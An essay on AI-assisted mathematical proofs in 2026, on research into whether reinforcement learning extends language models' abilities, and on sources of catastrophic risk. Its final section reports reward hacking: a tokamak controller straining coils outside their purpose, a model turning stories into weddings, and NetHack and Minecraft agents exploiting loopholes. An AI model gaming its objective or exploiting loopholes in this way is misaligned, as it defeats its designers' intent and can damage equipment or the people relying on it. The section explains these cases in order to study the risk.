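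Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. The proof came sooner than many mathematicians expected, though few were surprised by its conclusion. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had put a 10% chance on AI or anyone else solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

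Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in the summer. It did not succeed, but it unexpectedly improved a longstanding result about how many of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line.

The successful proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s for a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Suppose you want to limit the number N of solutions to an equation. You construct a polynomial of degree d that has a zero at every solution, and you arrange for each zero to count m times, as the zero of (x − 3)² at x = 3 counts twice. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros counted in this way, so

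Nm ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m.

If the degree is 100 and every zero counts ten times, the equation has at most ten solutions. The method needs each zero to count many times, and for polynomials you can check this by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so nobody knew how to do the same for primes.

Alpöge has described his own part as finding the initial approach. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He combined two ideas in a simplified setting, one of which was itself new, and led Claude to the corresponding situation for primes. They then used a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, so that each lift had roughly the same effect as one more repeated zero. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain about √X long, which would mean a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.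 Alpöge expected that suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The strategy therefore built on earlier human work and had human guidance, but the step that made it work for primes was new. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a first look at the proof, which seemed to use the full strength of two large bodies of modern theory, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

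The proof is less strange than its size suggests. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that it consisted of about 17.5 million lines of Lean, but that the final argument needs only 6.6% of them. The rest builds the tools, many of them from established theories that nobody had yet written out in Lean.

People had failed to find a proof in 167 years, which suggests that their chance of success in any one year was low. But most of those years came before the tools existed, so the chance may have been rising. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. If the draft had been correct, it would have shown that people could prove the hypothesis without AI. Torres notes that several people using AI models had reported problems in it within about eight hours, and that mathematicians were still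 working through it days later.

### Navier–Stokes and the work that came before it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that within a finite time the speed becomes infinite somewhere in the fluid. One version of the Millennium Prize problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, as long as the force is smooth too.

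Expectations about the answer had shifted. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity, or blowup. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo showed that the simpler Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, could blow up inside a cylinder, and opinion began to change. Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that mathematicians now widely expected Navier–Stokes to blow up under a smooth force, and that a proof in the near future looked "very feasible". He posted this a few hours before OpenAI announced a proof.

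The human plan came from Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It builds a flow in layers:

1. Start with a smooth flow and the smooth force that produces it.
2. Add a small ripple with a much finer wavelength.
3. Let the existing flow amplify the ripple until the ripple dominates.
4. Adjust the outside force slightly so that the equations still hold.
5. Repeat with ever finer ripples, so that the speed becomes infinite in the limit.

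The fourth step is the difficult one. If an adjustment has size a and oscillates with frequency N, its slope is about aN, the slope of its slope is about aN², and so on. For the total force to stay smooth, the adjustments have to shrink faster than any power of N grows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced blowups this way, but their forces were not smooth enough for the prize.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up the plan with Alpöge and several AI models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They released it with two related results just before midnight on 7 September, earlier than they had intended. Tao thought their version of the method would probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

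OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, when staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The staff set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. For Navier–Stokes, they told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, which avoids the bias of someone who already believes one answer.

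The first success was on an easier problem. About 100 agents proved in some 50 hours that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, which surprised OpenAI's researchers. The company then moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler proof, and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded, with about 10,000 agents, found a vortex that stretches as it spirals inward, in which enormous terms cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

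Even if all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, their combined work would equal about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars. Martínez-Zoroa had developed the layered technique in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, so the human plan was about five years old.

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much OpenAI owed to the earlier team. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of his and Alpöge's method had reached OpenAI, and that its researchers then used a model to finish the work with a single prompt sent in the preceding days. He said he did not know whether anyone had used their data and was not accusing anybody, according to eChai's introduction to Buckmaster (2026), in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*.

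OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI also claimed that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he contacted Alpöge to coordinate the two releases and learned only later that the pair had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes. Bubeck accepted on the evening of the announcement that OpenAI's method was similar to theirs, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*.

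Outsiders can't settle what OpenAI knew. Even on OpenAI's own account, the rumour mattered, because news that somebody has solved a problem gives others reason to think it is worth an expensive attempt. Whether the result counts as unanticipated or as faster human work depends less on this dispute. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called those two the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish it themselves. This is the clearest speed-up among the famous results because there was already a public plan, one obvious obstacle and a written forecast of success, though nobody knows how long people would have needed without AI.

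On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, that Navier–Stokes can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they published a readable proof of the same result for Euler. AI did much of the work on both. The Navier–Stokes proof starts from a computed approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this approach one of the expected paths to the result, so this work was also close to a speed-up, though many people had not expected the result so soon.

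### FunSearch and programs that people can read

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, is a much smaller system and a clearer example of how machine search and human insight can alternate. One of the problems it worked on, the cap set problem, resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 cards. The cap set problem is to find the largest such collection when there are n features instead of four.

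With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and the best collection that anyone had found contained 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), searched for programs that build collections, and not for the collections themselves:

1. The researchers wrote a program that takes cards in order of priority and keeps each one unless it would complete a set. They left open the function that decides the priorities.
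2. A language model received some of the best versions of that function so far and wrote a new one.
3. A checker ran the program, rejected anything invalid and counted the cards.
4. The system stored good functions in several separate groups, so that one early success would not take over the whole search.
5. The cycle repeated, usually for around a million attempts.

One of the resulting programs builds a collection of 512 cards. The language model did not have to be reliable, because the checker discarded its mistakes.

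People would have learned little from a list of 512 cards about why it worked, but they could read the program. On a related problem, whose solutions are used to build very large collections, the researchers noticed a symmetry in the code that nobody had told the system to look for. The 12 positions fell into four groups of three, and rotating the positions within a group left the whole solution unchanged.

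The researchers then restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which left far fewer options, and found larger ones. These raised a lower bound on how fast the largest collections grow. In the long run, each extra feature multiplies the maximum size by at least 2.2202, up from the previous bound of 2.2180. People would probably not have noticed the symmetry without the machine's first solution, and the machine reached the better bound only after they used that symmetry to narrow its search.

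Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system of the same kind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. If three months is typical, the 23 improvements represent almost six years of expert work. AlphaEvolve's results are therefore mostly speed-ups. Measurements across this many problems are rare, and this one is fairer than a list of successes because it includes the failures.

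### The race to simplify AI proofs

Checking a proof doesn't require anybody to understand it. Since October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, mathematicians have been trying to turn AI proofs into arguments that people can learn from.

One of those results rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function. They would lie very close to 1, far from the line where the Riemann hypothesis puts them. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had spent decades trying to show that they don't exist. Within weeks of the release, mathematicians were posting simpler and simpler proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Ben Green of Oxford obtained one through conversations with an OpenAI model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called that proof particularly elegant. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge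 undergraduate, tried to use more elementary tools, which shortened the proof to three pages.

Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled another version, says he rarely reads AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. People can therefore understand at least some of these results quickly, though often with AI's help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have also worked through OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

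The full Riemann proof is a much harder case. Volunteers first trimmed the 17.5 million lines by about a fifth. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a longer edition for reading. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the short edition proves exactly the same theorems and passed six separate checkers.

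Jay estimated that 76,000 lines would correspond to just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that the original would fill 250,000 pages if written out. Alpöge later called the 250,000 figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would reduce Jay's estimate to about 310. Both estimates are probably too low, because tightly written code takes more explanation per line.

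Progress then slowed. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, found that volunteers had made more than 2,000 further changes to the longer edition by 27 November, but had reduced the number of definitions and results behind the final theorem by only 1.5%. He thinks small edits have run out and the next large reduction needs a new mathematical idea. Dehaye had been working on a shorter version himself, and was shocked by how many of his ideas the AI work used.

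A shorter proof isn't necessarily one that people understand. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said in the first week that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November reduces the central inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses and doesn't prove any of them outright. A readable paper can also differ from the checked proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose work Torres summarises, showed that OpenAI's written argument for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its Lean version.

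De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. This complaint is fair for 17 million lines of code but too sweeping for AI proofs in general, since a number theorist can read Barreto's three pages in an afternoon. It does identify a gap between what Lean checks and what mathematicians want. Tao described solving famous problems as only a proxy for mathematical understanding, and a system that searches for any proof that passes the checker doesn't select for ones that people can follow.

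Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Hard problems have often been useful because people invented new methods while failing to solve them. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, Tao had urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining a result well, so that it gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett).

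## Whether training takes language models beyond what they could already do

The AI systems behind most of these proofs are language models, which learn in two main stages. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. They then apply reinforcement learning, often by having the model attempt problems and rewarding the answers that a verifier accepts.

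The first stage of training is the best reason to expect human-like output. A model scores well by giving a high probability to whatever a person would have written next, mistakes included, so its most likely answers tend to be answers people would give. But it also gives some probability to text that nobody has written. Researchers disagree about whether the second stage adds new solutions or makes a model faster at finding solutions its base model could already produce.

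### Counting attempts

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the next try, so researchers let it try many times. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once is about 63% in 100 attempts and about 92% in 256. If training raises the chance per attempt to 50%, a user needs two attempts on average instead of 100, but the model could already solve the problem before this training, given enough attempts.

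Researchers usually average pass@k over a whole test, and training can raise that average for small k while lowering it for large k. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 1% of the time, and training might raise the first rate to 50% and lower the second to zero. The average score would then rise from 1% to 25% with one attempt per problem, but fall from 92% to 50% with 256 attempts.

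### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues found something like this in a large set of experiments from April 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a Llama model with 8 billion. They sampled up to 1,024 answers to each problem.

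The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test of university-level science and mathematics, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. More training widened the gap. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results on competition problems that it had not trained on:

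| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They also found that a base model gave its trained version's answers about as high a probability as its own more typical answers, but they checked only two problems.

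Their results include a few exceptions. On MATH500, an easier test, models trained with each of the six methods they compared scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at 256 attempts. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had missed, but it missed four that the base model had solved.

AlphaGo also started by learning from people, and reinforcement learning took it well beyond them. Yue and colleagues suggest that language may be different because a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every step, while a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from. With that many options, random exploration almost never produces a correct answer. Starting from a pretrained base model makes correct answers common enough to learn from, but it also keeps the search close to what the model already does.

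Distillation, in which developers train a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what small models could solve. A distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. The stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show where the new solutions originally came from.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

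Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. High scores when a model gets many attempts at each problem can therefore make a base model look better at reasoning than it is.

Wen, Liu and colleagues made this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (June 2025). Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each piece of reasoning several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

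By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The gain was small on two easier tests and zero on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning even if nobody checks the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time, and a fifth of the model's attempts are sound. The average success rate is then 26%. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt with the average of its group. Sound attempts succeed at a rate 64 points above the average and unsound ones at a rate 16 points below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But if none of the attempts are sound, the method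 has no sound reasoning to reinforce. The proof explains how a model becomes more reliable, but doesn't show that it can learn to solve something entirely new.

Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They removed AIME 2024 problems with easily guessed answers, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Base models also caught up in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass every test. Even when a trained model still leads after 1,024 attempts, the base model might find the solution with more.

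### Changing one token in 25

A more recent approach is to change the base model's text as it writes and measure how much of the benefit of training appears. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 120 AIME problems.

| Intervention | Correct with one attempt |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.0% |
| Force the answer to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
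| Insert "Wait" at points set by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Use the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differ | 18.4% |
| None (trained model) | 19.3% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and starting the base model's answers with that word recovered about a third of the improvement from training. Taking about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90% of it. Each of these tokens also changed everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the answers became almost twice as long.

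Most of the borrowed tokens looked like ordinary changes of wording. In one successful answer, the trained model's "Wait" came just after a total and led into a check for double counting. The trained model used "Wait" almost six times per answer, but adding the word by a fixed rule made the base model perform worse. This suggests that the trained model had learned when to pause.

Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which favours whole answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. On the AIME problems, it did no better than taking the most likely token at every step. If training only made the base model's likely answers more likely, power sampling should have recovered much of the gain.

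With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, while a combination of the two solved 67.5%. The combination's lead was statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly missed significance over the base model. It also needed more compute per attempt, because both models had to run at every step. The result shows that a trained model can contain useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@256 score. Zhang and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

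### Problems the starting model never solves

The clearest evidence that training gives a model new abilities would be a problem that the model never solves before training and often solves afterwards. Plain reinforcement learning is badly suited to producing such cases. GRPO reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most require new reasoning.

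It is also hard to show that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail all 256 attempts about 8% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks 976 problems over the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them. By the end, it solved 38 of those but no longer solved 152 of the 711 it had solved before.

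Some of the changes were luck. If a problem's difficulty stays the same and the model solves it only once in 512 attempts, that success is as likely to come before training as after it. Chen and colleagues calculate that chance is an unlikely explanation only when the model has at least five successes before training and none after, or the reverse. Three of the 38 gains met that standard, compared with 32 of the losses, so the experiment is stronger evidence that training removed solutions than that it added them.

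Chen and colleagues think the losses come from how researchers divide training among problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem in every round. Even one success in eight suggests that 256 attempts would almost certainly include another, so more practice on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can make the model settle on fewer approaches. When Chen and colleagues concentrated training on problems with few or no successes and penalised the failed attempts, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four tests. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems, in a single training run.

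Longer training has had mixed effects. In the standard version of that experiment, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised average pass@1 on two harder tests by only 0.4 points, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. But Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that prolonged training expanded the range of problems a model could solve on puzzles made from letters, where its base model did poorly.

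Training might add more new abilities on tasks that take several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first had to look up who the director was. With one attempt, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model, but with 64 attempts it solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77.

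Zhai and colleagues describe their result as a genuine expansion of what the model can do. After training, the model solved five questions it had failed before and failed one it had solved, but a split that uneven happens by chance about one time in five. A model that solves a question on 1% of attempts also has a better than even chance of failing all 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model using strategies it already had more often, which sounds more like a speed-up.

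Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present much stronger evidence in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In a typical puzzle, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. The researchers invented a new written language for describing the factories, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training text.

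A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If its average chance of success had been as high as 1 in 4,000, the researchers would have had at most a 4% chance of seeing no successes at all. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. They then trained it in two stages:

1. They gave partial credit for each test case that a factory handled correctly. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions.
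2. They switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, then it rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

By any practical standard, the training extended what the model could do. It required partial credit, which came from people who knew what a correct factory should do. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier examples also let a model learn a task it had never solved.

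The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model's success rate stayed at zero throughout training. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues taught a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It learned to combine skills it had practised separately, but it almost never solved cases that called for a different kind of solution. The sorting puzzles were new to the model, but people had designed them and knew how to solve them, so learning to solve them did not take the model beyond what people could already do.

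### A one-in-a-billion solution

Even the model that failed 12,800 times probably had some tiny chance of writing a correct factory. Language models normally give every token at least a little probability, so in some sense they can already produce any solution that fits within the length limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random tokens would spell out a correct answer. A 1,000-token solution with a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts, and nobody would say that a random token generator can do mathematics.

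A claim that a model can solve a problem needs to specify a limit on the number of attempts, just as a claim that an outcome is "human-reachable" needs to specify a limit on time and effort.

| Chance per attempt | pass@256 | Attempts for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 69 |
| 1 in a million | 0.026% | 693,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000026% | 693 million |

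A user who makes one attempt a minute would need about 1,300 years to make 693 million attempts. If training raised the chance of success on each attempt to 1 in 2, the same user would expect an answer in two minutes. In theory this is only a speed-up, but in practice the user can now solve a problem that was out of reach. Whether a problem is out of reach also depends on the user's resources, since 10,000 copies of the untrained model could make 693 million attempts in 48 days.

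Training can greatly increase a model's success rate without teaching it anything exotic. Suppose a solution depends on 30 decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting them all right is about one in a billion. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 98%, that chance rises to about 55%. Zhang and colleagues found that a small share of tokens accounted for most of the benefit of training, which is consistent with this explanation, although nobody knows how many of those tokens mattered.

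The same example shows why partial credit helped with the factories. With eight attempts per round, a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of success would need about 125 million rounds, on average, to earn its first reward for a complete solution. But it would get the first five decisions right in one attempt out of 32, so rewards for partial progress would come often enough for it to learn from them.

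Repeated attempts are also useful only if somebody can recognise the correct one. A verifier can pick out one valid proof among millions of bad ones, but no such check exists for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, so a user might rely on the model's most frequent answer. At a success rate of p = 0.5, that answer will usually be correct, while at p = 0.01 it probably won't be. When there is no check, even a modest speed-up can therefore let people use solutions that they couldn't have identified before.

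This undermines the conclusion that a trained model can't do anything new if its base model gives the solution some probability. It doesn't overturn the narrower results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts. For those problems, training did reduce the number of attempts needed.

A base model may already be able to produce solutions that no person would have found. FunSearch, for example, set its record with a language model that received no further training during the search. So even if reinforcement learning only made models faster, it could still lead to solutions nobody had foreseen.

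### Small open models and the strongest systems of 2026

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues note that most such studies stop at 32 billion because the training is expensive. The companies that build the strongest models don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models.

The loss of solutions at large k is one of the results least likely to carry over unchanged to large-scale training. Chen and colleagues could reduce or reverse it by choosing different training problems, and a company with more varied problems and a larger budget has more ways to do the same. The small search agent was trained on only 200 questions, so its results are weak evidence of what such training can achieve.

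A stronger base model should also get stuck less often, because it will occasionally solve some hard problems that a small model always fails, and reinforcement learning can reinforce those successes. A larger model may therefore be able to learn the puzzle family on which a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate stayed at zero.

Zhang and colleagues also limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, while OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for days. A longer task usually contains more decisions that have to go right, so small improvements in each one multiply into a larger increase in the chance of finishing. This gives some reason to expect training to extend what models can do more on long tasks than it did on school competition problems.

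The 2026 proofs show that the strongest systems can reach results nobody had written down, but we can't tell from them how much reinforcement learning contributed. Training, the number of attempts and human guidance all played a part. To separate their effects, a company would have to give the base model the same tools, verifier and number of attempts, and see whether it ever found the proof.

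## What each view implies about catastrophic risk

People who disagree about whether AI produces surprises often also disagree about why it might be dangerous. Some think a capable system is most likely to cause a catastrophe by doing something nobody thought to prevent. Others think familiar harms would be enough to cause one if they came faster than people could respond.

The worry that AI systems will cause harm nobody anticipated follows from how selection works. A search for high scores compares options only by what its objective measures. If two options score equally well and one causes damage the objective doesn't count, nothing in the search favours the safe one. People who use a search because it finds good solutions they couldn't have predicted should therefore expect it to find some harmful ones too.

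### The tokamak controller

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, so that atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy. The plasma becomes unstable unless a control system keeps adjusting the currents in the magnetic coils. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years refining conventional controllers, and many doubted that a neural network trained by reinforcement learning could do the same job.

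Dharna and colleagues quote an interview with Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project. The first successful network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It used coils that were there for a different purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that no engineer would have designed a controller to do it. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new strategy, but asked the team never to use it again because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team retrained the network without access to those coils, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

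The objective rewarded a stable plasma but did not account for strain. The clever part of the solution was also harmful, and the harm did not lower its score. Riedmiller says reinforcement learning exploits whatever it can "without the notion of whether it's a bug or whether it's intended".

But the physicists already knew that using the coils this way would strain the machine. They were surprised that it worked, and nobody had forbidden it because nobody had expected the network to do it. The experts could therefore have foreseen the harm, but they hadn't included this knowledge in the network's rules. Nothing broke, and Riedmiller doesn't say how large the strain was.

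### Reward hacking and stronger search

Dharna and colleagues distinguish two overlapping kinds of reward hacking. In one, the reward is flawed. For example, a team at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that a second model would rate as positive. The second model gave especially high ratings to text about wedding parties, so the first learned to turn stories into wedding parties, and did this with every story the researchers tried.

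In the other kind, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a loophole. In the computer game NetHack, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in a dungeon. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, which was unprecedented, but it never left the first level. It found and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations in which every monster's appearance changes at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the success check counted it as the Oracle.

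Earlier agents had attempted the same task without finding this trick. The researchers suspected that their method found it by exploring the game more thoroughly. If so, testing an objective on a weak optimiser may reveal little about what a stronger one will do with it.

Greater skill can also make reward hacking less attractive. In Minecraft, an agent found a menu glitch that earned the reward for making an item without making it. A version that had learned the early game better from human players didn't develop this habit. Fake items can't be used to make better ones, so an agent that could already make real tools earned more by continuing to make them. A stronger optimiser has an incentive to abandon a trick only when the intended solution scores higher.

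### How selection favours errors

Suppose each option has a true value V, and people can measure it only with an error X. The proxy is then

U = V + X.

If V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million standard normal draws is about 4.86, so the highest proxy score among a million options is about 4.86 × 1.41 = 6.9. On average, half of that score comes from V and half from X, so the true value of that option is about 3.4.

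The proxy scores the winning option at twice its true value of 3.4, and a search using a perfect measure would have found an option worth 4.9. But 3.4 is still far better than the average of 0, and a longer search would find an even better option.

The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. A standard normal error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x² for any x above 1, one error in 100 exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 1,000.

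| Options searched | True value of the winner with normal error | True value of the winner with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

If the error in a proxy score is heavy-tailed, a search of a million options almost always picks the one with the largest error, and that option's true value is close to average. Searching harder makes the proxy score much higher and the real result worse.

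*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for the way developers train language models. They often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the damage from a faulty reward. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward under this penalty while becoming barely more useful. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, stronger optimisation under the penalty can keep making the model more useful.

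In both columns of the table, the winning option is still no worse than average, so independent errors waste effort but don't cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would require that raising the score harms something people care about, as it did when the network strained the tokamak.

### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which this must eventually happen. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these four attributes at 100. The designers reward the system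 only for revenue and engagement quality because the other two attributes are harder to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The system can help at first by moving all four to 5, which raises the total to 20. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which makes the total only 14.1.

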